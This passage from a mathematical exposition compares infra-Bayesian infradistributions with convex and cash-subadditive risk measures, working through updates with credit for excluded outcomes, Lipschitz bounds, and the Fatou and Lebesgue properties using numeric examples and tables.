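with masses 0.8 and 0.5. These masses are the probabilities that the two models gave to the observation.

To renormalise, we need the lowest values of the payoffs 0 and 1. They are 0.1 and min { 0.9, 0.75 } = 0.75. Subtracting 0.1 from both constants and dividing everything by 0.65 gives

(0.769, 0.462; b = 0) and (0.308, 0.462; b = 0.231).

The masses are now 1.231 and 0.769. Their ratio is still 0.8 to 0.5, so they still show how well each model predicted the observation.

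The updated infradistribution is not cash additive. A sure payoff of 0.5 is worth 0.5 × 1.231 = 0.615 under the first pair and 0.5 × 0.769 + 0.231 = 0.615 under the second, so h(0.5) = 0.615. The two values agree because the payoff of 0.5 on the remaining outcomes and the credit of 0.5 on the excluded one give 0.5 in all three outcomes. This has expectation 0.5 under every probability measure, which renormalising turns into (0.5 − 0.1)/0.65 = 0.615.

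### Why the agent keeps the credit

A simpler rule would condition each probability measure separately and discard the third outcome. This gives (0.625, 0.375) and (0.4, 0.6), both with mass 1 and constant 0. The result is crisp again, but the rule can reverse a choice the agent made before the observation.

For example, suppose the agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 in the first outcome and 0 in the second, and one that pays 0.42 in both. Both options give 0.5 in the third outcome. The values are as follows.

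| | Bet | Sure 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the observation, under μ₁ | 0.600 | 0.436 |
| Before the observation, under μ₂ | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| Worst case before the observation | 0.450 | 0.436 |
| Worst case after conditioning each measure separately | 0.400 | 0.420 |
| Worst case after the infra-Bayesian update | 0.538 | 0.517 |

Before the observation, the agent prefers the bet. If it then conditions each measure separately, it switches to the sure payoff, even though it had planned for that observation. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the original preference because, before renormalisation, it gives each option the same worst-case value that the option had as part of the full plan. Renormalisation then subtracts 0.1 and divides by 0.65, which preserves the order.

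### A credit for excluded outcomes is not a penalty

A penalty measures how seriously to take a model. In the update example, both models started with constant 0, so the agent took both fully seriously. After the update, μ₂ has a constant of 0.231 because it gave the excluded outcome a higher probability, and therefore more credit, than μ₁ did. The constant does not reflect any new doubt about μ₂. Changing the credit from 0.5 to 0 would remove it without changing the evidence for either model.

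For a crisp starting point and a uniform credit g, the mass also determines the constant. If an updated measure has mass λ, the original measure put probability 1 − λ on the excluded outcomes, so the constant before renormalisation is g(1 − λ). Here g = 0.5 and the masses are 0.8 and 0.5, so the constants are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A penalty function is much less constrained, because it can assign different penalties to any two probability measures.

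A single constant can also combine the two meanings. If μ₂ had a penalty of 0.1 before the observation, its updated constant is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, where 0.1 is the penalty for relying on μ₂ and 0.25 is credit for the third outcome. The pair (0.2, 0.3; b = 0.35) does not separate these two parts. Evaluating payoffs requires only their sum, but we cannot infer the agent's confidence in a model from the constant alone.

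### Credits of zero and one

The choice of credit can change which model determines a decision. In the example, μ₁ and μ₂ differ only in how they divide a probability of 0.7 between the first and third outcomes, with μ₁ giving more to the first. The worst case is therefore μ₁ if the payoff at the first outcome is below the credit for the third, and μ₂ if it is above. The following table gives the renormalised pairs for three credits, along with the divisor used in the renormalisation.

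| Credit | Divisor | Pair from μ₁ | Pair from μ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | (1, 0.6; b = 0) | (0.4, 0.6; b = 0) |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | (0.769, 0.462; b = 0) | (0.308, 0.462; b = 0.231) |
| 1 | 0.80 | (0.625, 0.375; b = 0) | (0.25, 0.375; b = 0.375) |

The divisor takes the place of the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule. It equals the lower of the two models' probabilities, 0.5, if the credit is 0, and the higher, 0.8, if the credit is 1. Diffractor and Kosoy show that updating a prior over several infradistributions multiplies each one's weight by its own divisor, just as Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the evidence.

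With a credit of 0, both constants are 0. Diffractor and Kosoy call an infradistribution homogeneous if h(af) = ah(f) for all a ≥ 0. This holds exactly when every minimal point has constant 0. The masses may still differ from 1, so a homogeneous infradistribution need not be crisp. An update with credit 0 preserves homogeneity because it adds nothing to constants that are already 0.

With a credit of 1, both pairs satisfy λ + b = 1. Diffractor and Kosoy call an infradistribution cohomogeneous if

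h(1 + af) = 1 − a + ah(1 + f) for all a ≥ 0,

which holds exactly when λ + b = 1 at every minimal point. The condition becomes easier to understand if we measure payoffs from 1 instead of 0. Let k(f) = h(1 + f) − 1. The condition then says that k(af) = ak(f), so cohomogeneity is homogeneity with 1 as the origin. A pair (m, b) contributes

m(1 + f) + b − 1 = m(f) + (λ + b − 1)

to k, so its constant in the new coordinates is λ + b − 1. The scaling argument for coherent risk measures shows that the smallest constant must be 0 or infinite, which gives λ + b = 1. An update with credit 1 preserves this property too. It moves the mass of the excluded outcomes into the constant, so the sum λ + b stays the same, and renormalising keeps it equal to 1.

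For payoffs between 0 and 1, a credit of 0 always makes μ₂ the worst case, so the agent acts on the model that gave its observation the lowest probability. With a credit of 1, it always acts on μ₁, the model that gave the observation the highest probability, and h(f) is the ordinary conditional expectation of f under μ₁. Diffractor considers a credit of 1 more sensible for an agent that does not care about the excluded outcomes, even though a credit of 0 might seem the natural way to express indifference.

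### The constant as the probability of an added outcome

If λ + b ≤ 1, there is another way to read an a-measure. Add two outcomes to X, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Then

λE_μ[f] + b = λE_μ[f] + b × 1 + (1 − λ − b) × 0,

which is an ordinary expectation on the enlarged space. The original outcomes have total probability λ, the added outcome worth 1 has probability b, and the added outcome worth 0 has the rest. Diffractor uses this description for infra-Bayesian functionals on payoffs between 0 and 1 that need not meet the normalisation h(1) = 1. If they do meet it, λ + b is at least 1 for every pair in H, so it must equal 1. The outcome worth 0 then has probability 0, and the infradistribution is cohomogeneous.

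The pairs in the update example fit this reading before renormalisation. The first has mass 0.8 and constant 0.1, which leaves 0.1 for the outcome worth 0. The excluded outcome had probability 0.2 and utility 0.5, so splitting its probability evenly between utilities 1 and 0 keeps the expected value the same. After renormalisation the first pair has mass 1.231, which cannot be a probability. If the credit is 1 instead, the reading still works after renormalisation, and the pair from μ₂ assigns probability 0.25 to the first outcome, 0.375 to the second and 0.375 to the added outcome worth 1.

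A penalty on a probability measure can be read as a probability only if it is 0. With λ = 1, the condition λ + b ≤ 1 allows only b = 0, because the original outcomes already have all the probability. In the entropic example from the previous section, the measure (0.9, 0.1) has penalty 0.368, so its mass and constant add up to 1.368. If every minimal point has mass 1 and satisfies λ + b ≤ 1, every constant is 0 and the infradistribution is crisp.

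### Risk measures with masses below one

Mathematical finance also has measures of mass less than 1, although they arise for a different reason. El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, object that cash additivity requires the position and the reserve to be in the same unit. A regulator sets a reserve in today's money against a payoff in future money, and the rate that converts one into the other may be unknown. They therefore replace cash additivity by cash subadditivity, which in utility form is

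h(f + c) ≤ h(f) + c for every c ≥ 0.

An extra unit of future money is worth at most one unit today.

Suppose a regulator takes the ordinary expectation over two equally likely outcomes and knows only that the discount factor lies between 0.8 and 1. The worst case multiplies gains by 0.8 and leaves losses at full value. A payoff of (10, −10) is then worth ½ × 8 − ½ × 10 = −1, a sure gain of 10 is worth 8, and a sure loss of 10 is worth −10.

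El Karoui and Ravanelli prove that every convex risk measure of this kind has the representation

h(f) = inf { m(f) + α(m) : m ≥ 0 and m(1) ≤ 1 },

and that the minimal penalty is α(m) = sup over f of { h(f) − m(f) }. In general the measures are only finitely additive, but continuity from below makes them countably additive. El Karoui and Ravanelli wrote thirteen years before infra-Bayesian theory appeared, so we have to make the comparison from the definitions. Their formula for the minimal penalty is the formula for the smallest constant of an a-measure. A cash-subadditive functional on continuous payoffs thus gives a set of a-measures (m, α(m)), none with mass above 1.

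The bound on the mass follows from half of the argument that gave mass 1 in the cash-additive case. Masses above 1 are still impossible because a sure loss of c lowers h by at most c, but masses below 1 are now possible because h(c) may grow more slowly than c.

El Karoui and Ravanelli obtain their representation by a different route, which also uses an added outcome. They let a position pay f on the original outcomes and a fixed amount x if the counterparty defaults, and define

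ĥ(f, x) = h(f − x) + x.

Adding c to both f and x raises ĥ by c, so ĥ is cash additive. Cash subadditivity of h makes ĥ increasing in x. The standard theorem therefore represents ĥ by probability measures on the enlarged space. Each of these consists of a measure m on the original outcomes and a probability 1 − m(1) of default. Its penalty is

sup over f and x of { h(f − x) + x − m(f) − (1 − m(1))x } = sup over f and x of { h(f − x) − m(f − x) },

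which is α(m). Setting x = 0 recovers h, because ĥ(f, 0) = h(f).

Here the missing mass 1 − λ is the probability of an outcome that pays 0, and the constant is still a penalty. In the infra-Bayesian reading with λ + b = 1, the missing mass is the probability of an outcome worth 1, and there is no penalty. Both readings can apply to the same pair, such as (0.25, 0.375; b = 0.375) from the update with credit 1. A financial analyst could read the missing 0.375 as the probability of default with no compensation and the constant as a penalty of 0.375, while an infra-Bayesian agent could read the missing mass as the probability of an outcome worth 1, with no penalty. Every payoff f has the same value under both readings, so h alone does not determine which reading applies.

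The mass can also be a discount factor. If h has no upper bound, El Karoui and Ravanelli write it as a worst case over discount factors λ between 0 and 1:

h(f) = inf over λ of λh_λ(f), where h_λ(f) = inf over Q of { E_Q[f] + α(λQ)/λ }.

Each h_λ is cash additive in future money. The quotient b/λ from the start of the section is the penalty in future money, and b is its present value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 2 at the end of the period is a penalty of 1.8 today.

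Before renormalisation, the infra-Bayesian update stays within this class of functionals. If h is cash additive, its unnormalised update is h(Lf + (1 − L)g). Raising f by c ≥ 0 raises the payoff inside h by at most c everywhere, so the value rises by at most c. After renormalisation the value can rise by more than c, as in the main example, where the updated functional has h(0) = 0 but h(0.5) = 0.615.

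Rescaling so that h(1) = 1 would also remove information that the financial theory needs. If the discount factor is between 0.8 and 1, h(1) = 0.8 is the worst-case present value of one unit of future money. Rescaling would change the range of possible masses from [0.8, 1] to [1, 1.25]. This makes no difference to an agent that only ranks options, but a regulator using the rescaled values would demand the wrong reserve.

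### Which recent papers keep the constant

The founders of infra-Bayesian theory often omit the constant in their recent work. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, without knowing how each generates outcomes. Each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, a closed convex set of probability measures, and an adversary picks the distribution of outcomes from that set on every round. The benchmark for the agent's performance is the lowest expected value over the credal set, so it corresponds to a crisp infradistribution.

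*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) makes the same choice in a more general setting. It defines an imprecise belief as a non-empty closed convex set of probability distributions and its expectation as the minimum over the set. The paper also uses measures with mass below 1, as weights over models in a quantity that bounds the agent's losses from learning. These measures are not part of a belief about outcomes, and they have no accompanying constant.

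A probable reason is that these agents never have to account for the value of an excluded outcome within a round. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a single decision can be a complete policy for an episode, and a single outcome can be the whole sequence of events that follows. The agent evaluates the whole policy before the episode starts. It learns between episodes by a procedure modelled on a prediction market, which does not require applying the infra-Bayesian update to a crisp set. An agent that replanned mid-episode would face the problem in the three-outcome example, where conditioning each measure separately reversed the agent's choice.

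*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a 2026 paper by a different group, keeps the constant in a first working implementation for simple decision problems. The agent stores pairs (λμ, b), updates them by the rule above and renormalises. The paper identifies the constant as the feature that separates its method from credal sets. It uses the same function to score the remaining and excluded histories, so the credit is the return the agent would have earned on the excluded histories, not a number chosen separately.

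Keeping the constant adds little computation. The update before renormalisation is linear in (m, b), so it maps the segment between two pairs to the segment between their updates. For example, the midpoint of μ₁ and μ₂ is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), and its update is (0.35, 0.3; b = 0.175), halfway between the two updated pairs. The agent therefore only has to store and update the extreme minimal points, each with one extra number.

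## Do the Lipschitz conditions match?

Adding 1 to a payoff in every outcome raises m(f) + b by the mass of m. The masses in H therefore limit how fast h can change with the payoff, and the Lipschitz condition expresses such a limit. Let ‖f − g‖ be the supremum norm of f − g, the largest difference between the two payoffs in any outcome. Then h is Lipschitz with constant L if

|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ L‖f − g‖ for all payoffs f and g.

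The later version of infra-Bayesian theory requires some finite L, while the axioms for convex risk measures already imply L = 1.

### Why risk measures have constant 1

The bound derived earlier for compact spaces holds on any outcome space, because monotonicity and cash additivity alone give, for all f and g,

h(f) ≤ h(g + ‖f − g‖) = h(g) + ‖f − g‖.

The Lipschitz constant cannot be smaller than 1, since adding 1 to a payoff raises its value by exactly 1. A constant of 1 means that if a bank's estimate of a position's payoff is wrong by at most 2 in every outcome, its capital requirement is wrong by at most 2.

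The argument does not use concavity, so Value at Risk, which is monotone and cash additive but not convex, also has Lipschitz constant 1. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) gives the result in this generality, and also that the acceptance set is closed in the supremum norm. Closedness follows from the Lipschitz bound. If acceptable payoffs fₙ converge to f, then h(f) ≥ h(fₙ) − ‖f − fₙ‖ ≥ −‖f − fₙ‖, which tends to 0, so f is acceptable. The infra-Bayesian Lipschitz condition therefore does not exclude any monotone, cash-additive functional.

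The same review also gives a Lipschitz bound for comonotonic additive functionals. Two payoffs are comonotonic if they never rank two outcomes in opposite orders, and h is comonotonic additive if h(f + g) = h(f) + h(g) for all such pairs. If h is also monotone, it is positively homogeneous and Lipschitz, unless it is 0 everywhere. A sure amount c is comonotonic with every payoff, so h(f + c) = h(f) + c·h(1), and the same argument gives the Lipschitz constant h(1). An infradistribution has h(1) = 1, so comonotonic additivity would make it cash additive and, with positive homogeneity, crisp.

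### What concavity gives without cash additivity

The other axioms for infradistributions imply less. *Loss-Based Risk Measures* (2011) shows that monotonicity and convexity alone make a risk measure continuous in the supremum norm. A short calculation gives slightly more. Suppose that h is increasing, concave and finite on all bounded continuous payoffs, that f and g have values between −R and R, and that d = ‖f − g‖ is positive. Then

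h(f) − h(g) ≤ h(g + d) − h(g) ≤ d(h(g) − h(g − 1)) ≤ d(h(R) − h(−R − 1)).

The first and last steps use monotonicity. The middle step uses concavity, which implies that each further unit of sure money adds no more value than the one before. So h is Lipschitz on any set of payoffs with a common bound R, but the Lipschitz constant may grow with R.

Expected exponential utility shows that it can grow without limit. Normalised so that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, it is

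h(f) = (1 − E_P[e^(−f)]) / (1 − e^(−1)).

This functional is increasing, concave and finite for every bounded payoff. Its certainty equivalent is the entropic functional −log E_P[e^(−f)], which is cash additive and so has Lipschitz constant 1. For constant payoffs, the two functionals compare as follows.

| Sure payoff | Normalised expected utility | Its rate of increase | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
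| 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.58 | 0 |
| −1 | −2.72 | 4.30 | −1 |
| −5 | −233.20 | 234.79 | −5 |

The third column grows without bound as losses grow, so expected exponential utility has no finite Lipschitz constant L and is not an infradistribution on all bounded payoffs. But it ranks every pair of payoffs in the same order as the entropic functional, because each is an increasing function of the other. The Lipschitz condition therefore restricts the scale on which h measures value, as well as the preferences behind it. That scale matters in infra-Bayesian theory, which uses a prior to average the values of several hypotheses.

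On payoffs between 0 and 1, expected exponential utility is Lipschitz, with constant 1.58. But concavity no longer guarantees continuity on this narrower range. With a single outcome, let h(0) = 0 and h(f) = ½ + ½f for 0 < f ≤ 1. This function is increasing, concave and normalised, but no set of a-measures can reproduce its jump at 0. The first version of the theory must therefore also assume some form of continuity.

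### The constant is the largest mass

For an infradistribution, the smallest Lipschitz constant equals the largest mass among the minimal points, or the supremum of their masses if none is largest. To prove that the masses bound the constant, suppose that no minimal point has mass above Λ. Fix a payoff g and any ε > 0, and choose a minimal point (m, b) that values g at no more than h(g) + ε. For every payoff f,

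h(f) ≤ m(f) + b = m(g) + b + m(f − g) ≤ h(g) + ε + Λ‖f − g‖.

Letting ε tend to 0 and exchanging f and g shows that h has constant Λ.

For the converse, suppose first that h applies to all bounded continuous payoffs and has constant L. Let (m, b) be any element of H, with mass λ. Comparing values at a sure loss of c gives

b − λc ≥ h(−c) ≥ −Lc.

Hence (λ − L)c ≤ b for every c > 0, which is possible only if λ ≤ L.

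This argument also shows how to find the Lipschitz constant from h. The ratio −h(−c)/c is at most L and at least λ − b/c for every pair in H, so it tends to the largest mass as c grows. Similarly, h(c)/c tends to the smallest mass. For the one-outcome example h(f) = min { 2f, ½ + ½f }, the two limits are 2 and ½, the masses at the ends of its segment of minimal points. For expected exponential utility, the first limit is infinite.

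Payoffs in [0, 1] rule out the large losses this test needs, and the bound holds only for minimal points. The first version of the one-outcome example contains the pair (3, 0), for instance, although h has Lipschitz constant 2 there. Diffractor and Kosoy handle this case by separating convex sets. Given an affine function above h with slope greater than L, they construct a lower one that is still above h but has slope at most L, so the original pair was not minimal.

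There is also a proof that extends h to all continuous payoffs. Let e(g, f) be the largest amount by which g exceeds f in any outcome, or 0 if it never does, and define

h_L(f) = sup over g with values in [0, 1] of { h(g) − L·e(g, f) }.

The extension h_L is increasing, concave and Lipschitz with constant L. It agrees with h on [0, 1], because monotonicity and the Lipschitz condition give h(g) ≤ h(f) + L·e(g, f). Every a-measure in the set for h_L has mass at most L, by the argument with sure losses. Adding all sa-measures to that set gives a closed, convex, upper complete set with the same values as H on payoffs in [0, 1], so it equals H by duality. A minimal point of H cannot result from adding a non-zero sa-measure, so it already belongs to the set for h_L and has mass at most L. In the one-outcome example, the extension is min { 2f, ½ + ½f, 1 }, and its set does not contain (3, 0).

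In the first version, then, the "bounded" infradistributions are exactly the Lipschitz ones. Limiting the mass confines their minimal points to a compact set because the constants of minimal points never exceed 1. If b > 1, the pair (m, b) is not minimal, since it is the sum of (0, 1), which always belongs to H, and the non-zero sa-measure (m, b − 1). On the space of all bounded payoffs, the constants can be unbounded even if every measure has mass 1, as relative entropy shows when X is infinite. Compactness in that setting concerns only the measures, and it also depends on where their mass lies.

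Diffractor and Kosoy state in a separate proposition that h has Lipschitz constant L = 1 exactly when no minimal point has mass above 1. A normalised functional cannot have a smaller constant, since h(1) − h(0) = 1.

### Why the first version allows unbounded masses

For payoffs in [0, 1] and a fixed probability measure μ, let h(f) = √E_μ[f]. This is an infradistribution in the first version, with the representation

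√E_μ[f] = inf over λ > 0 of { λE_μ[f] + 1/(4λ) }.

The two terms have product E_μ[f]/4, so their sum is at least √E_μ[f]. If E_μ[f] is positive, equality holds when λ = 1/(2√E_μ[f]).

| Expectation of f | Value h(f) | Mass λ | Constant 1/(4λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.005 |

As the expectation falls to 0, the mass grows without bound, so h is not Lipschitz. But it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that payoffs that differ by less than δ have values that differ by less than ε. This holds because |√s − √t| ≤ √|s − t|. For example, payoffs that differ by at most 0.0001 have values that differ by at most 0.01. The later version cannot include this functional, because no finite concave function on the whole real line has infinite slope at 0.

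The first version admits it for the sake of completeness, the property that sequences whose members become arbitrarily close to one another have limits in the same space. Diffractor and Kosoy measure the distance between two infradistributions by the largest difference between their values for any payoff in [0, 1]. Consider

hₙ(f) = min { nE_μ[f], √E_μ[f] } for n = 1, 2, 3, …

Each hₙ is a bounded infradistribution with Lipschitz constant n. It differs from √E_μ[f] by at most 1/(4n), with the largest gap where E_μ[f] = 1/(4n²). The sequence therefore converges uniformly to √E_μ[f], which is not Lipschitz. If the definition required a Lipschitz condition, the sequence would have no limit in the space, but uniform limits do preserve uniform continuity.

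Diffractor and Kosoy call the weaker requirement weak minimal-boundedness but state it as a condition on h, not on the minimal points. The extension h_L lets us restate it in terms of masses. If h is uniformly continuous and payoffs less than δ apart have values less than ε apart, then for L ≥ 1/δ the function h_L exceeds h by at most ε on [0, 1]. All a-measures of h_L have mass at most L and belong to H, so the pairs in H with mass at most L determine every value of h to within ε. For the square root, masses up to 25 give every value to within 0.01. After renormalisation, the functions h_L are bounded infradistributions that come arbitrarily close to h, so relaxing the Lipschitz condition to uniform continuity adds only limits of bounded infradistributions.

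Convex risk measures do not have this gap because they all share the Lipschitz constant 1. If |hₙ(f) − hₙ(g)| ≤ ‖f − g‖ for every n, the same inequality holds in the limit.

### Constant 1 without cash additivity

An increasing h has Lipschitz constant 1 exactly when it is cash subadditive. The Lipschitz condition gives h(f + c) ≤ h(f) + c for c ≥ 0, and the converse follows from the argument for risk measures, with this inequality in place of the equality. The limit of 1 on the masses in El Karoui and Ravanelli's representation is therefore the same condition as the one in Diffractor and Kosoy's proposition, except that the payoffs differ.

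Lipschitz constants below 1 are possible in finance because h need not satisfy h(1) = 1. El Karoui and Ravanelli consider a reserve in future money that a bank converts into today's money at the price of a bond. If a bond that pays 1 at the end of the period costs 0.95 today, the converted value has constant 0.95, and an error of 100 in the future payoff changes today's reserve by at most 95. *Loss-Based Risk Measures* studies measures that depend only on losses and charge a sure liability at face value. The convex ones are cash subadditive. An example is h(f) = E_P[min(f, 0)], which has constant 1 but values every sure gain at 0, so no rescaling can make h(1) equal to 1.

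Even a normalised functional with constant 1 need not be a risk measure. Let

h(f) = min { E_μ[f], ½E_μ[f] + ½ }.

The two pairs have masses 1 and ½, so h has Lipschitz constant 1, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, but a sure payoff of 2 is worth only 1.5. Testing sure losses would not reveal the failure, because any normalised infradistribution with Lipschitz constant 1 satisfies h(c) = c for all c ≤ 1. For c between 0 and 1, applying the Lipschitz condition between 0 and c gives h(c) ≤ c, and applying it between c and 1 gives h(c) ≥ c. For c below 0, the Lipschitz condition gives h(c) ≥ c and concavity gives h(c) ≤ c.

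If payoffs are limited to [0, 1], this h is the expectation under μ, which is cash additive. But a Lipschitz constant of 1 still doesn't guarantee cash additivity on that range. With two outcomes x and y, let h(f) = min { f(x), ½f(y) + ½ } instead. The payoff that is 0.75 at x and 0 at y has value 0.5. Adding 0.25 in both outcomes raises the value only to 0.625, whereas cash additivity would require 0.75.

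Updating can also raise the Lipschitz constant above 1. In the three-outcome example with a credit of 0.5, the initial infradistribution was crisp and had constant 1, but the largest mass after renormalisation was 1.231. When the values from one stage become the payoffs of another, the bounds multiply, so ten stages with constant 1.231 have a combined bound of about 8. For infinite sequences of stages, Diffractor and Kosoy therefore assume that every stage has constant 1 and also that h(c) ≥ c for every sure amount c.

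If h(0) = 0 and h applies to all bounded payoffs, these two assumptions imply cash additivity. For c ≥ 0, the Lipschitz condition gives h(c) ≤ c, so h(c) = c. For c < 0, concavity gives h(c) ≤ −h(−c) = c, so h(c) = c here too. Cash additivity is equivalent to h(c) = c for every sure amount c.

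## What does the Fatou property do, and does infra-Bayesian theory need it?

A Lipschitz bound ensures that h converges when payoffs converge uniformly, meaning that the largest difference across outcomes tends to 0. Payoffs can also converge at every outcome without converging uniformly. For example, the payoff that is 1 on all numbers above n and 0 elsewhere tends to 0 at every number as n grows, but its largest value stays at 1. Its expectation tends to 0 under a countably additive measure, but may not under one that is only finitely additive. Whether countably additive measures are enough to represent h depends on how h behaves under this weaker kind of convergence.

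The natural numbers provide a case where they are not. Let

h(f) = lim inf f(k) as k → ∞,

the lower limit of the payoff. A payoff that loses 1,000 in each of the first million outcomes and then alternates between 1 and 2 has value 1. This h is increasing, concave, cash additive and positively homogeneous, so −h is a coherent risk measure. The representation that Föllmer and Knispel give for bounded measurable payoffs therefore applies, and h(f) is the lowest expectation of f over all finitely additive probability measures that give every finite set probability 0.

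No countably additive measure contributes to this value. If Q is countably additive, some n satisfies Q(k > n) ≤ ½. A payoff of t > 0 on the numbers above n and 0 elsewhere has value t, but its expectation under Q is at most t/2. The minimal penalty of Q is therefore at least t/2 for every such t, so it is infinite.

### The theorem with a reference measure

The standard remedy fixes a probability measure P and treats two payoffs as the same if they differ only on an event of P-probability 0. This requires h to give such payoffs the same value. If P is uniform on [0, 1], for example, the requirement excludes h(f) = f(½), because changing f only at ½ changes h(f).

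Under this assumption, the following conditions on a convex risk measure ρ = −h are equivalent:

1. h(f) is the infimum of E_Q[f] + α_min(Q) over countably additive probability measures Q that have a density relative to P.
2. h has the Fatou property: if payoffs fₙ with a common bound converge to f almost surely, meaning outside an event of P-probability 0, then h(f) ≥ lim sup h(fₙ).
3. h is continuous from above: if bounded payoffs fₙ decrease to a bounded payoff f almost surely, then h(fₙ) tends to h(f).
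4. ρ is weak-star lower semicontinuous. Payoffs fᵢ converge to f in the weak-star sense if E_P[fᵢZ] tends to E_P[fZ] for every P-integrable Z.

According to Föllmer and colleagues, Delbaen obtained the representation in 2002 for coherent risk measures, and Föllmer and Schied extended it to convex ones.

The Fatou property allows the value of a payoff to jump up in the limit but not down. The lower limit violates it. For each n, the payoff that is 1 above n and 0 elsewhere has value 1, but as n grows these payoffs converge to 0, which has value 0. In terms of risk, the holder could withdraw 1 from each of these positions but not from their limit.

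### How the proof works

The representation implies the Fatou property because countably additive measures obey the dominated convergence theorem: if bounded payoffs fₙ converge to f almost surely, then E_Q[fₙ] tends to E_Q[f]. Since h(fₙ) ≤ E_Q[fₙ] + α_min(Q) for every n,

lim sup h(fₙ) ≤ E_Q[f] + α_min(Q).

Taking the infimum over Q gives h(f) on the right.

Continuity from above is the Fatou property restricted to decreasing sequences, and it implies the full property. Let gₙ be the supremum of fₙ, fₙ₊₁, fₙ₊₂ and so on. Then gₙ decreases to f, and h(fₙ) ≤ h(gₙ) by monotonicity, so lim sup h(fₙ) ≤ lim h(gₙ) = h(f).

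The harder step is going from sequences to the weak-star topology, where sequences do not generally determine whether a set is closed. By cash additivity, ρ is weak-star lower semicontinuous exactly when the acceptance set A is weak-star closed. By the Krein–Šmulian theorem, a convex set of bounded payoffs is weak-star closed if, for every r, its members with values between −r and r form a weak-star closed set. We write A_r for the set of members of A with values between −r and r.

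Suppose payoffs fₙ in A_r converge to f in the L¹(P) norm, meaning that E_P[|fₙ − f|] tends to 0. A subsequence then converges to f almost surely, so h(f) ≥ 0 by the Fatou property, and f is also in A_r. A_r is therefore closed in the L¹(P) norm. Because A_r is convex, it is also closed when convergence is tested only against bounded functions Z. Weak-star convergence is tested against all integrable Z, including the bounded ones, so A_r is weak-star closed too.

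Once A is weak-star closed, the separation proof for finite sets of outcomes carries over, with an integrable density Z in place of the list of weights.

The middle of this argument depends on the reference measure because it provides a single norm, E_P[|f|], whose convergent sequences have almost surely convergent subsequences. This lets us use a condition on sequences to prove closedness in a topology.

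Boundedness also matters, because on some Orlicz spaces, which can contain unbounded random variables, a coherent risk measure can have the Fatou property but lack the dual representation. *Closedness of convex sets in Orlicz spaces with applications to dual representation* (2016) shows that these are the spaces where the defining convex function and its conjugate both fail a condition limiting how much a function can grow when its argument doubles. The counterpart of the Krein–Šmulian theorem fails on these spaces.

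### The infimum and the Lebesgue property

On the natural numbers, the infimum

h(f) = inf f(k)

has the Fatou property, because the point masses represent it with penalty 0. But its values can still jump up. The payoffs that are 1 on the numbers up to n and 0 elsewhere increase to the payoff 1. Each has value 0, even when n is a million, while the limit has value 1.

The Lebesgue property requires h(fₙ) to tend to h(f) whenever payoffs fₙ with a common bound converge to f almost surely, which rules out jumps in both directions. Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi introduced the name in *Law invariant risk measures have the Fatou property* (2006), though the property had appeared earlier under other names.

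Average value at risk has this property. Let P(k) = 2^(−k) for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and let the level be 0.01, so no event can be more than 100 times as likely as it is under P. Consider the payoff that is 1 up to n and 0 above. Under the worst measure, the numbers above n have probability 100 · 2^(−n), capped at 1. The value is therefore 0 for n ≤ 6, about 0.22 for n = 7 and about 0.90 for n = 10, and tends to 1 as n grows.

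| | Lower limit | Infimum | Average value at risk, level 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the payoff 1 above n, 0 elsewhere | 1 for every n | 0 for every n | 0 for every n ≥ 1 |
| Value of the payoff 1 up to n, 0 elsewhere | 0 for every n | 0 for every n | Tends to 1 |
| Fatou property | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lebesgue property | No | No | Yes |
| Countably additive measures with finite penalty | None | All | Those with density at most 100 |

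Without the Lebesgue property, it is also possible that no countably additive probability measure attains the infimum in the representation. For example, the functional that maps each function to its infimum has the value 0 at f(k) = 1/k, but every such measure gives f a positive expectation. The point masses at 1, 2, 3 and so on all have penalty 0, but no subsequence of them converges to a probability measure on the natural numbers.

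Jouini and colleagues prove that these failures always occur together. Suppose that h is cash additive, has the Fatou property and satisfies h(0) = 0, and that L¹(P) is separable, meaning that some countable set of integrable functions comes arbitrarily close to every other. The following conditions are then equivalent:

1. h has the Lebesgue property.
2. h is continuous from below: if bounded payoffs fₙ increase to a bounded payoff f almost surely, then h(fₙ) tends to h(f).
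3. Every finitely additive probability measure with a finite penalty is countably additive and has a density relative to P.
4. For every c, the densities of the measures with α_min(Q) ≤ c form a weakly compact set.
5. For every bounded f, some Q with a density attains the infimum of E_Q[f] + α_min(Q).

Here measures converge "weakly" when the expectation of every bounded measurable payoff converges to its expectation under the limit measure. For the sets in the fourth condition, weak compactness is equivalent to uniform integrability, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every measure in the set gives probability below ε to every event whose P-probability is below δ.

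The Lebesgue property implies that the measures with penalty at most 1 are uniformly integrable. Suppose they are not. Then, for some a > 0, there are measures Qₙ among them and events Bₙ such that Qₙ(Bₙ) ≥ a and the indicators of Bₙ tend to 0 almost surely. If a = 0.1, for example, a position that loses 20 on Bₙ and nothing elsewhere has value at most 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1. But these positions converge almost surely to the payoff 0, which has value 0, so h does not have the Lebesgue property.

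Weak compactness also ensures that the infimum is attained. If f has values between −R and R, then h(f) ≤ R, while E_Q[f] + α_min(Q) exceeds R for any Q with a penalty above 2R. The infimum can therefore be taken over measures with penalties of at most 2R. These measures form a weakly compact set on which the sum is lower semicontinuous, so it has a minimum.

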